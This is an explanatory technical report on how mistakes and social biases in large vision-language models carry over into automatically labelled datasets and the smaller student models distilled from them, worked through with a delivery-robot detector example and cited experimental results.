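# How errors and biases pass from large vision-language models into the datasets they label and the smaller models trained on them

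## How large models label data and train smaller ones

A vision-language model learns from images paired with text, and can then match, classify, locate or describe what an image shows. Developers use the largest of these models to do work that people used to do by hand, such as drawing boxes around objects or writing captions, and then train smaller models on the results. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. Automated labelling means having a teacher label a dataset instead of human annotators. Each label the teacher produces is called a pseudo-label, and the student is trained on it as if it were correct. Distillation means training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs.

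Student models can learn a teacher model's mistakes this way along with its skill. Some mistakes are harmless. Others are social biases, which are systematic differences between groups of people, such as those defined by gender, skin tone or age, in a model's errors or associations. Either kind can appear in a product whose makers never saw the data that caused it.

Developers accept this risk partly because a teacher labels images far faster than people do, at a tiny fraction of the price, and partly because the teacher can be too big for the hardware the product runs on. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes distilling teacher models that are too big for the company's vehicles into smaller students that run onboard, and Waymo (2026) gives the same reason for its teacher-student models. The small detectors in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues,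 2026), built for devices with limited computing power, take between 1.7 and 11.8 milliseconds per image on a modest graphics processor. There is no census of how common it is in 2026 to use large models this way, but developers' own accounts make it look routine. The version of YOLO26 that accepts text prompts learns partly from pseudo-labels. For *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), Meta assembled a dataset with 1.4 billion object outlines that models labelled without any human involvement. NVIDIA presents its driving model Alpamayo 2 Super as, among other things, a source of automatic labels and an offline teacher.

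### Naming objects without a fixed list of classes

The basic mechanism is easiest to see in CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Each training step uses a batch of N images and their N texts. Training raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings in the N matching pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched pairs. Cosine similarity is highest when two embeddings point in the same direction.

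This training doesn't use a list of classes. Someone who wants to sort street photographs into bicycles, dogs and buses writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a bicycle", and runs the sentences through the text encoder. CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with each sentence's embedding, and a function called softmax turns the similarities into probabilities that sum to one. CLIP then picks the class with the highest probability. This method, called zero-shot classification, reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

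A drawback is that the wording of the prompt now defines the task. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one a bird and one a machine, and a text encoder given only the word cannot tell them apart. Radford and colleagues raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points just by putting "A photo of a" before each class name. CLIP was also weak at recognising German traffic signs and at judging the distance to the nearest car, which is a concern for anyone planning to label street scenes with a similar model.

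CLIP produces one result for a whole image, whereas an open-vocabulary detector finds each object separately, for whatever names the user types. *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers* (Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2022) introduced OWL-ViT, a detector of this kind made with few changes to a CLIP-style model. The image encoder in such a model cuts a picture into patches, computes an embedding for each, and normally pools the embeddings into one. OWL-ViT removes the pooling and attaches two small components to every patch embedding. One predicts the coordinates of a box, and the other compares the patch embedding with the text embedding of each name. The detector therefore returns one score per name for every candidate box. The scores need not sum to one, since an object can be both a "person" and a "cyclist". Some newer detectors keep this design. *WeDetect*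 (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2025), for example, treats detection as a search for the image regions that best match a text query.

Detectors also remain sensitive to wording. In *LexiDet-OVD*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) gave four detectors different phrasings of the same request, such as "bicycle" and "bike", and measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. The best and worst phrasings differed by about 5 to about 30 points, depending on the detector and the dataset. In one image, OWL-ViT drew the same box around a person at a food truck for both "person" and "human", but gave it a score of 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". With a cut-off of 0.10, only "person" would produce a label.

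### A detector for a delivery robot

Suppose a company runs delivery robots on pavements and wants each robot to detect pedestrians, cyclists, dogs and traffic cones with a small onboard model. One operator describes a similar setup in The Robot Report, with onboard models that pick out the main things a robot needs to navigate and a large vision-language model in the cloud that interprets the whole scene. The company has many unlabelled photographs. It could have a large model label them and then train the small model on those labels, but errors can enter at every step. Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) tested essentially this pipeline in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, using 445 training runs on web photographs and driving scenes.

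1. The company collects photographs. If its robots mostly work by day in two cities, cyclists at night will be rare in the training data, and no teacher is to blame for that.
2. An engineer writes a prompt for each class. Griffin and colleagues found that some teachers left classes with ambiguous names, such as "rider" in driving scenes, entirely unlabelled. Even a clear noun can leave the boundary of an object open. Carion and colleagues give the case of whether "mirror" includes the frame, and they collected test annotations from three experts because a single phrase often has more than one valid reading.
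3. The teacher runs over the photographs and returns boxes with scores, including whatever it gets wrong. Its mistakes may be older than the teacher itself. According to *Vision-Language Model for Accurate Crater Detection* (2026), the makers of OWLv2, the successor to OWL-ViT, trained it on boxes that OWL-ViT had drawn, using about 2 billion images. A company that labels with OWLv2 is using a former student as its teacher.
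4. A confidence threshold discards every box whose score is too low. Raising it removes false boxes and also real objects the teacher was unsure about. A discarded box does active harm, because ordinary detector training treats unlabelled regions as background. The missed cyclist becomes an example of an empty road.
5. People may check the labels, or another model may. For SAM 3, Carion and colleagues fine-tuned language models on human accept-or-reject decisions and used them as verifiers, which roughly doubled the speed of labelling. A mistake that the labelling model and the checking model have in common gets through.
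6. The student trains on the surviving labels. The smallest student in Griffin and colleagues' experiments had 2.6 million parameters, against 72.9 million for one of its teachers, so it may fail at distinctions the teacher makes easily. It may also pick up shortcuts of its own from the photographs.
7. The company tests the student and installs it. This is where an inherited error should come to light, but if the teacher also labelled the test photographs, a student that repeats the teacher's mistakes scores full marks for them. The test needs reference labels, which people have made or checked independently of the teacher. Once the robots are out, they collect more photographs, and the teacher labels those as well.

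### What passes from teacher to student

The robot's detector learns from hard labels, which give each object a box and a single class name. Hard labels pass the least information from the large model to the smaller one, and they are the easiest to audit because anyone can open the dataset and inspect them.

A soft label keeps the teacher's full set of class probabilities for an image, and the extra numbers carry a lot of information. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, point out that a good classifier gives a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a much smaller one of being a carrot. They say such ratios show how the model generalises. They also distilled a handwritten-digit classifier into a student whose training images included no 3s. After they raised the student's baseline score for that class, it recognised 98.6% of the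 3s in the test set, although all it had learned about 3s came from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits. A model like CLIP has no fixed classes, so Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DIME-FM*, trained their student to match the teacher's similarity scores between images and sentences instead.

A student can also copy the teacher's internal features, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. Training usually minimises the squared distance between the two models' features for the same image, ‖f_teacher(x) − f_student(x)‖² (Sathyam and Li, 2025, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*). A variant matches the distances and angles between pairs of images. Developers often reuse part of the teacher instead. Sun and colleagues kept CLIP's text encoder unchanged and trained only a new image encoder, so the student started with any associations between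 words that the text encoder had learned. When developers freeze a reused image encoder and train a new top layer, even perfect human labels change only how that layer uses the features.

The last route is generated text. A teacher writes captions, answers to questions or explanations, and the student learns to write similar ones. NVIDIA lists written reasoning traces about driving scenes among the outputs of Alpamayo 2 Super. Free text can contain claims that no list of classes would allow, including claims about things that are not in the picture.

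### The distillation loss

Training on soft labels uses a standard formula. A classifier first computes a raw score zᵢ for each class i, its logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. Ordinary use sets it to 1, and higher values spread probability over more classes. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, then has two parts:

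L = α · T² · CE(teacher at T, student at T) + (1 − α) · CE(true label, student at 1)

CE is cross-entropy, which is small when the student puts its probability where the target does. The mixing weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts against the true label. The factor T² is there because the gradients from the first part, which drive the learning, shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T². Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two parts. (Some papers write the first part as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The two differ only by a term the student cannot affect.)

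Take a photograph of a cyclist standing beside a bicycle, for which the teacher's logits are 6 for pedestrian, 4 for cyclist and 1 for traffic cone. The teacher is wrong, and its soft labels look like this:

| | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Traffic cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.876 | 0.118 | 0.006 |
| T = 4 | 0.528 | 0.320 | 0.151 |

At T = 1, the two parts of the loss merge, and the student in effect learns to match a weighted average of the teacher's probabilities and the true label. With α = 0.5, that average is 0.438 for pedestrian and 0.559 for cyclist, the correct answer. With α = 0.9, it is 0.788 for pedestrian and 0.207 for cyclist. The average favors the teacher's mistake once α exceeds about 0.57. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the teacher's, and mistakes like this one carry over at such weights.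 A fully automated pipeline has no true label, so the second part of the loss either disappears or uses another pseudo-label.

A high temperature does not by itself soften the mistake the student learns. At T = 4 the wrong class, pedestrian, still ranks first, though it leads by only 0.21. A student that reproduced the T = 4 probabilities exactly would have the teacher's logits, up to an additive constant, and would be 87.6% confident in the wrong answer once developers returned it to T = 1 for use. Real students are usually too small to match their targets exactly, so the temperature does affect which of the teacher's behaviors they reproduce best. Experiments are needed to determine the direction of that effect.

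### Measuring errors

Precision is the share of a model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the model labels correctly. Griffin and colleagues count a box as right when it has the correct class and the area it shares with the reference box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. If the robot company's reference labels contain 100 cyclists and the teacher draws 80 cyclist boxes, of which 60 are right, precision is 60/80, or 75%, and recall is 60/100, or 60%.

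Neither number measures whether the errors fall evenly across groups of people. *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) uses two common measures of this. Demographic parity difference is the gap between the highest and lowest rates of positive predictions among the groups. Equalized odds difference is the larger of two gaps between groups, one in true positive rate (recall for the positive class) and the other in false positive rate.

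Say the robot also has a classifier that flags people about to step into its path, and the company tests it on 100 adults and 100 children.

| | Stepping out | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 20 | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 26 |
| Children | 40 | 28 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 34 |

The demographic parity difference is only 0.34 − 0.26 = 0.08, but the equalized odds difference is 0.20, because the true positive rate is 0.90 for adults and 0.70 for children. The false positive rate is 0.10 for both. The robot overlooks children three times as often as adults. A perfect classifier would have a larger demographic parity difference, 0.20, because a larger share of the children were stepping out. For this reason, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou advise caution with demographic parity when the groups' true rates differ a lot.

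### Inheritance and its lookalikes

Two teachers with the same recall can pose very different risks to a student. If both miss 10% of cyclists, one might miss them at random while the other misses nearly every cyclist seen from behind at dusk. The second teacher's error is systematic, meaning that it recurs for a recognisable kind of image. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, but a student can learn a systematic one as if it were part of the task.

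In this report, a student model inherits an error or bias from its teacher if it would not have had that flaw when trained without that teacher. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024) uses "catastrophic inheritance" more broadly, for any harm that flawed pre-training data cause when developers adapt a large model to a new task. Finding the same flaw in teacher and student is not enough to establish inheritance, because the student might have had the flaw anyway. If both models miss cyclists at night, for example, the student's own training photographs may contain few of them, or the student may be too small for the task.

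Researchers can separate these explanations by training a control student, a model of the same size trained on the same images but with labels from a different source, usually people. The control student therefore has the same gaps in its photographs and the same limits of a small model. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou trained such students on the true labels alone, five times from different random starting points, because results vary somewhat by chance even when the training is otherwise identical.

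Griffin and colleagues' driving experiments include one clear case of an inherited error and one of an error with another cause. On "rider", their small student scored 0 out of 100 in average precision when it learned from the labels of YOLO-World, one of their teachers, and 31.3 when it learned from human labels on the same images. The student was the same size both times, and they trained every student from scratch, so neither size nor reused features can explain the difference. The student inherited this error from YOLO-World's labels. On "train", the student scored about 0 with either set of labels, so the teacher's labels cannot explain that failure. Student size also has a measurable effect. On a set of web photographs, replacing human labels with YOLO-World's lowered the smallest student's score by about 4 points on average, while moving up to the next size of student, with human labels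 throughout, raised the score by about 6.

Amplification occurs when a student inherits an error or group gap from its teacher and the student's is larger. If a teacher misses 10% of adult cyclists and 20% of child cyclists, and its student misses 15% and 35%, the gap has doubled from 10 points to 20. Researchers can test whether the teacher caused this by training a control student of the same size on human labels. If the control student also has a 20-point gap, the cause is more likely the photographs or the size of the model.

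## Automated labels for objects and scenes

The quality of automated labels depends heavily on the object. Large models label people and cars in ordinary photographs well enough that a smaller model trained on those labels performs nearly as well as one trained on human labels. They do much worse on rare objects and on familiar objects in unfamiliar places, and they sometimes label things that aren't in the picture. Most of these problems don't show up in a dataset's average accuracy.

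### Rare, unexpected and absent objects

Griffin and colleagues examined the labels their three teacher models gave to the rarest class in each dataset. The teachers labelled a steak knife as an ordinary knife, and either labelled a car battery as a box or missed it. Grounding DINO, one of the teachers, labelled hair driers that were prominent in the picture but missed one that appeared outdoors. The teachers also tended to miss small or partly hidden vehicles in heavy traffic.

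The outdoor hair drier suggests that an object's surroundings can matter as much as the object. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested this on street scenes in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*. They started with 179 photographs, each with one annotated object, and had an image generator replace that object with others, about 20 per photograph, using prompts made of random dictionary words. In certain scenes the detectors missed almost every generated object, whatever it was, while in most scenes they missed none. The object's location and the wording of the detector's prompt affected the results more than the kind of object did. At a low confidence cut-off of 0.1, Grounding DINO missed 25 of the 179 real objects when the prompt was "object" and 61 when it was "obstacle on the street". YOLO-World missed 46 with "object on the street"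 and 170 with "obstacle on the street".

These prompts are vaguer than the ones a company would use for labelling, and the painted objects did not look fully realistic. But a miss that recurs in the same place is a systematic error. If a delivery robot photographs the same awkward corner every morning, its dataset will contain many objects in a spot where the teacher misses nearly all of them.

Models that answer questions in text can give the usual answer for a familiar object even when the picture plainly shows something different. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, edited pictures of familiar things, such as by adding a leg to an animal or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked five leading models from early 2025 to count such features. The models answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. On the edited pictures, their average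 accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the wrong answer the researchers had predicted, usually the correct number for the normal version. Accuracy was 2.12% on animals with an extra leg. Telling the models to double-check barely helped, and GPT-5 and Grok-4, released later in 2025, did similarly badly.

When Vo and colleagues removed the background, accuracy rose by 21 points, to 38%, so the surroundings caused part of the error. They also trained a simple classifier on the output of such models' vision encoders, and it counted legs with 95.26% accuracy. This suggests that the encoder's output included the extra leg and that the mistake probably arose later, in the language model. If so, a student that reuses only the vision encoder might avoid this error, while a student that trains on the model's written answers would learn it directly.

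The 17% figure is closer to a worst case than to a labelling error rate, because it applies to pictures that contradict what a model has learned about a familiar thing, such as a dog with five legs. Few datasets contain five-legged dogs, but some pictures of this kind do occur in street scenes, such as a cyclist on a cargo bike with three wheels.

Models also report objects that are absent, and these errors come in groups too. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched a web-scale image collection for pictures that make a model answer "yes" to a question such as "Can you see a dam in this image?" when there is no dam. Their program worked in four steps:

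1. A language model suggested scenes that might mislead the model, or an image generator produced a picture tuned to mislead it.
2. The program fetched real photographs that resembled the suggestion.
3. The detector OWLv2, with a very low threshold, rejected any photograph that might really contain the object.
4. For each photograph that still misled the model, the program fetched close neighbours to see whether the error recurred.

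Across 380 kinds of object and three models, this search found more than 19,000 clusters containing 950,000 images. One model reported dams in pictures of natural waterfalls. Another reported leopards in pictures of beads, perhaps because shops sell "leopard beads" with a spotted pattern. The images also misled seven other models, so using a second model as a checker may not catch these errors. Object detectors also report absent objects, to varying degrees. According to *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), the detector OmDet often finds objects that are not in the image, and cross-checking it against another detector reduces the problem.

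All of these scores date from 2025. By November 2026 the best general models rarely failed at simple tasks, but most of the remaining failures were visual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeat and every close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

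Kelly and colleagues built their test from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so everyday error rates should be lower. The inconsistency is still a problem for automated labelling, because a pipeline normally labels each photograph once. The detectors that label in bulk are also far smaller than the top-ranked models, so progress among the largest models improves a dataset only if someone uses them to label it.

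### Labels that pile up in a few classes

A teacher model can recognise every class to some degree and still assign far too many images to some classes and too few to others. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had CLIP label ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, which are spread roughly evenly across 1,000 classes. CLIP put more than 3,500 images into a single class, about three times the true number. Its labels were also skewed towards some classes on satellite images, handwritten digits and photographs of food.

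To find out why, Wang and colleagues averaged CLIP's embeddings of the images in each class and measured how close each average was to those of other classes. The ten classes with the fewest predicted labels had averages very close to those of other classes. When two classes are that close, a slight bias towards one is enough to shift most of the borderline images into that class.

A stricter confidence threshold does not solve this, and Wang and colleagues found that it could make the imbalance worse, presumably because images in easily confused classes rarely get a high score and so lose the most labels. A student they trained only on CLIP labels with confidence above 0.95 reached 55.7% on ImageNet, while the small version of CLIP that labeled the images reached 59.6%. With a correction for the imbalance, a student of the same size reached 68.3%. These scores are from 2022, but the comparison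 between the students still holds because they had the same teacher and the same images. The 12.6-point difference comes from how their training handled the labels.

The correction is called logit adjustment. During training, the program keeps a running average p̂ₖ of the probability that the model assigns to each class k. It then changes each logit before choosing a label:

adjusted zₖ = zₖ − λ · log p̂ₖ

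The number λ sets the strength of the correction, and Wang and colleagues used 0.5. Suppose the robot company's model has recently been assigning 60% of its probability to pedestrians, 30% to traffic cones and 10% to cyclists. For one photograph, the logits are 2.3 for pedestrian, 0.5 for cone and 2.0 for cyclist, so without the correction the label would be "pedestrian". The correction adds 0.26, 0.60 and 1.15 respectively, which raises the logits to 2.56, 1.10 and 3.15 and changes the label to "cyclist".

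Developers can also put the correction into the student's loss, as Zheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Assisted Debiasing and Smoothing for Foundation Model-Based Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe:

L = −log [ exp(z_label + Δ_label) / Σₖ exp(zₖ + Δₖ) ]

The offset Δₖ is larger for classes that the model predicts too often. One common choice is the logarithm of the ratio of a class's predicted frequency to that of the most frequent class. In the example, this gives 0 for pedestrian and log(0.1/0.6), or −1.79, for cyclist. The student then has to raise its cyclist logit by an extra 1.79 relative to pedestrian to reach the same loss on a cyclist as it would without offsets. The offsets are removed after training, but the student keeps this increase when it makes predictions.

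Zheng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten equal classes, with a classifier built on CLIP's image encoder. With only one human-labelled picture per class and no correction, a single class received about 35% of the pseudo-labels instead of 10%, and the final error rate was 31.2%. An offset based on predicted frequency lowered the error to 22.0%. Two refinements, one that allows for unreliable frequency estimates and one that estimates bias from the class names, lowered it to 3.2%. Labelling four pictures per class instead of one reduced the error about as much as the corrections did, to 2.6%, and adding the corrections then made no difference.

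The correction pushes labels towards an even spread, which is right for ImageNet but wrong for a street where pedestrians outnumber cyclists. Too strong a correction would relabel some pedestrians as cyclists. Wang and colleagues tested their method on a version of CIFAR-10 with very uneven classes, and it still raised accuracy from 62.3% to 71.4%. But logit adjustment can only reorder classes that the teacher has already scored, so it can't help when the teacher proposes no box for an object.

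Soft labels carry the unevenness into students as well. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PCoreSet*, observed that CLIP's class probabilities bunch into clusters and leave large regions of possible answers empty. Take a cluster with centre μ and radius r, and let α be the weight on the teacher in the distillation loss. If the student matches its training target to within a small error ε, its own predictions for those images lie within α·r + ε of the point

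(1 − α) · y + α · μ

where y is the true label. With α = 0.9, the centre of the cluster moves only a tenth of the way towards the truth. That much follows almost directly from the definition of distillation. The assumption that a real student gets close enough to its target needs evidence, and Kang and colleagues compared a distilled student with a control student trained only on a few human labels. The distilled student's predictions lay closer to the shifted clusters. It had also seen many more images than the control student, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. Distillation nevertheless improved accuracy on all 11 of their datasets, so developers with few labels have good reason to accept the clusters along with the gain.

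### Machine labels against human labels

Griffin and colleagues estimated how much time and money automated labelling saves, using four datasets of photographs that people had already labelled. The datasets contain 3.4 million objects. Drawing boxes around them by hand, at seven seconds per box, would take about 6,700 hours, and one of the cheaper annotation services would charge about $124,000. YOLO-World labelled the same photographs in 1.27 hours on one rented graphics processor, for $1.18.

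The $1.18 doesn't include the cost of the human labels needed to choose a threshold. Each dataset had a different best threshold, from 0.05 to 0.5, and Griffin and colleagues could find it only because they had human labels to compare with. A company that starts with unlabelled photographs must either pay for some reference labels or guess the threshold.

They used three teachers: YOLO-World, a close relative called YOLOE, and Grounding DINO, which is larger and more than ten times slower. To compare the teachers' labels with human ones they used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

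F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. The table gives the best F1 score that any teacher reached on each dataset. It also gives the smallest student's average precision, out of 100, after training on human labels and after training on YOLO-World's labels at a threshold of 0.2, the most reliable setting overall.

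| Dataset | Contents | Best F1 of machine labels | Student, human labels | Student, machine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Web photographs, 20 classes | 0.785 | 75.6 | 71.5 |
| COCO | Everyday scenes, 80 classes | 0.640 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| BDD | Driving scenes, 10 classes | 0.499 | 43.4 | 27.1 |
| LVIS | Everyday scenes, 1,203 classes | 0.215 | 8.7 | 5.9 |

On VOC and COCO, the student loses 5% to 7% of its score. That loss is acceptable, and developers can more than recover it by using the next larger student, which scored 76.8 on VOC and 53.8 on COCO with machine labels. On BDD the loss is 38%, even though the dataset has only ten classes of ordinary things, such as cars and traffic lights. Griffin and colleagues got their best machine-label result on BDD with labels from Grounding DINO, and that student scored only 29.8. They suspect that views from a moving car differ too much from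 the images the teachers learned from. A delivery robot's camera sits lower than a car's, so the robot company should probably expect results closer to BDD's than to VOC's.

The LVIS results are harder to interpret. The five rarest classes scored 0 with human labels too, so the teachers' labels don't explain those scores. But on bananas, which are among the most common objects in the dataset, the student scored 50.8 with human labels and 9.8 with YOLO-World's. Even a common object can lose most of its labels when the teacher has to choose among 1,203 names.

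Human labels aren't perfect either. Griffin and colleagues found people and bottles in VOC that the annotators had missed and the teachers had caught, and in one daytime driving scene YOLO-World's labels were better than the human ones. The test sets follow the human annotators' habits as well, which gives a student trained on human labels a small advantage that has little to do with accuracy. Neither point comes close to explaining a loss of 38%. (Griffin and colleagues work at Voxel51, a data-tools company, but they report the failures as plainly as the savings.)

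### False boxes and missing boxes

Every teacher in the benchmark could produce more or fewer labels than the human annotators, depending on the confidence threshold. VOC's training photographs contain 40,058 human-labelled objects, and YOLO-World's labels for the same photographs show the trade-offs at each threshold. The counts of correct, false and missing boxes below are approximate, calculated from the precision and recall that Griffin and colleagues report.

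| Threshold | Boxes kept | Correct | False | Objects missed | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60,026 | 35,800 | 24,300 | 4,300 | 71.5 |
| 0.5 | 40,028 | 31,400 | 8,600 | 8,600 | 68.1 |
| 0.8 | 23,872 | 22,400 | 1,500 | 17,700 | 61.2 |

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 removes about 22,700 false boxes but also loses about 13,400 real objects. The two sets of labels have similar F1 scores, 0.715 and 0.700, but the student model trained on the 0.8 set scores ten points lower than the one trained on the 0.2 set.

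The likely reason is that detector training treats unlabelled regions as background. For each region of a photograph, the student outputs a probability p that the region contains, say, a cyclist. In a standard form of the loss, the region's loss is −ln p if the dataset has a cyclist box there and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Suppose the student already gives a cyclist at dusk a probability of 0.9, which is what the company wants. If the box is present, the loss is 0.11. If the threshold has removed the box, the dataset doesn't record that the teacher was unsure, so the loss is 2.30, about 22 times as large, and training pushes the probability down.

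Now take 100 cyclists whom the student can't tell apart, and say the teacher's boxes survive for 30 of them. The average loss is

−0.3 · ln p − 0.7 · ln(1 − p)

and it is lowest at p = 0.3. If the robot ignores every box with a score below 0.5, it will ignore all 100 cyclists, although the teacher labelled 30. The student has amplified the teacher's error.

False boxes usually do less damage, provided they are scattered. If the teacher labels 20 out of 1,000 lamp posts as cyclists, the best predicted probability that a lamp post is a cyclist is 0.02, so the robot still drives past lamp posts. The damage is greater if the teacher mislabels nearly every lamp post of one design, because that error is systematic.

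Griffin and colleagues warn against high thresholds. They compared thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for 11 combinations of teacher and dataset. In all 11, a threshold of 0.8 gave the most precise labels but the worst student. A threshold of 0.2 gave the best student in nine, and recall predicted a student's score better than any other single measure of the labels.

A threshold can also be too low. At 0.2 on VOC, Grounding DINO produced 147,976 boxes, about three quarters of them false, and the student did better at 0.5. Different teachers' scores aren't on the same scale. At 0.8 on 70,000 BDD photographs, YOLO-World kept 21,053 boxes, while Grounding DINO kept 655, and the student trained on those 655 scored zero.

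One result seems to contradict all this: when the threshold for YOLO-World's labels on BDD rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the student's benchmark score fell only from 27.1 to 24.7, even though the labels' recall fell from 25% to 1.5%, leaving 98.5% of the objects to count as background. This is probably partly because average precision depends on the order of the student's confidence scores and not on their size. A student that gives cars 0.02 and empty road 0.001 ranks them correctly and can do well on the benchmark, but on a robot with a fixed cut-off of 0.25 it would output no detections. If this explanation is right, benchmark scores understate the harm that a high labeling threshold does in use.

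Developers can exclude uncertain objects from training instead of treating them all as background, so that the student learns neither that they are present nor that they are absent. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* reports that ignoring uncertain objects improved the training data and the final model, although that model writes text about images and does not draw boxes.

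### When a rare road user disappears

Using a single threshold for every class can eliminate one class and barely affect another. With YOLO-World's labels on VOC, the student scored 70.6 on dining tables at a threshold of 0.2, 47.5 at 0.5 and 0 at 0.8. Over the same range, its score for people fell from 84.0 to 81.6 and its score for sofas rose from 58.5 to 65.4, so no threshold was best for all three classes.

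A missing dining table is a nuisance. On BDD the classes that disappeared were people on two wheels. These are the scores of the smallest student at a threshold of 0.2, by source of labels:

| Class | Human | YOLO-World | YOLOE | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 51.1 | 42.7 | 39.5 | 32.7 |
| Bike | 33.3 | 24.9 | 20.9 | 25.1 |
| Rider | 31.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Motorcycle | 32.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
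| Average of all ten classes | 43.4 | 27.1 | 25.5 | 28.0 |

All three teachers fail on riders and motorcycles, so switching teachers or keeping only the labels common to all three would not have restored riders. Raising the threshold to 0.5 did not help much either, as the best score for riders with any teacher's labels was 4.4.

A loss like this has little effect on the average. If a detector with ten classes drops from 31.3 to 0 on riders and stays the same on the other nine, its average falls by about three points, which a developer could easily attribute to cheaper labels. The loss is even harder to see in overall recall. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 objects in the robot company's test set are cyclists. A detector that finds 90% of the other objects but no cyclists has an overall recall of 89.1%.

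The student may still detect some riders despite its score of zero for them. It detects some people and some bicycles, and it may well draw a "person" box around a rider, which the benchmark counts as a miss. That is safer than no box, but it is a problem for a robot that predicts where people will be in two seconds, because a cyclist covers several times as much ground as a pedestrian.

Griffin and colleagues think that more descriptive names in the prompt would probably recover missing labels. The company could try "person riding a bicycle" instead of "rider". It can also count the labels in each class before training, which would reveal any class with no boxes. Missing labels for cyclists seen from behind at dusk are much harder to notice, because these cyclists aren't a named class and so aren't counted separately. Someone has to decide in advance that they matter and collect reference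 labels for them.

For a class like this, the company should set a separate, lower threshold and accept more false boxes. Reviewers can quickly delete a false box, but they never see the boxes that a higher threshold would remove. The company could also pay people to label the class by hand. At $0.036 a box, the price Griffin and colleagues use for human annotation, labeling 10,000 cyclists would cost $360. Finding photographs that contain cyclists would cost more, because a teacher that misses cyclists is no help in searching for them.

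## Automated labels and captions for images of people

A teacher can make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others, and some of its labels concern things that a photograph doesn't show. Anyone can look at the picture and see that the teacher missed a cyclist, but "woman" is a guess if the cyclist wears a helmet and faces away from the camera. The robot company may need such labels even if its robots never describe anyone, because it has to know which people in its test photographs are women to find out whether its detector overlooks women more often than men.

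Wrong group labels can make a gap in detection rates between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the people in one group and 70% of those in another group of the same size. If a labelling model assigns a random 10% of each group to the other, the measured rates are 88% and 72%, and the 20-point gap appears to be 16 points.

### Biases in the teachers

In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) counted how often models gave people harmful labels. They cropped faces from two sets of videos whose participants had stated their own age and gender, and had several versions of CLIP and the captioning model BLIP-2 classify them. The models chose among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet plus "people" and "face". A result counted as harmful if most of a model's top five labels came from a list of 20 (18 apes and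 monkeys, "pig" and "cockroach").

On average, the models gave harmful labels to 72.9% of faces with darker skin and 21.6% of faces with lighter skin. For BLIP-2 the figures were 44.5% and 6.7%. The ratios are about 3.4 and 6.6, which Hazirbas and colleagues round up to 4 and 7. The rates are this high partly because almost all the available labels were names of animals or objects, so a developer with a sensible list of classes would see far fewer harmful labels. The list doesn't explain the gap between skin tones, though, because the same list was used for everyone. The errors were also systematic, with 245 of 5,566 people getting harmful labels in every one of their videos.

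BLIP-2 did better than CLIP on standard benchmarks, but the ratio of its harmful-label rates between skin tones was worse. One version of CLIP gave harmful labels to 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2 gave them to 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men. Switching the teacher from CLIP to BLIP-2 would therefore have reversed the gender gap and left the skin-tone gap in place. Many of BLIP-2's harmful labels had low confidence scores, so a threshold would have removed them. A threshold would have worked less well on the larger versions of CLIP, whose harmful labels had higher scores than those of the smaller versions.

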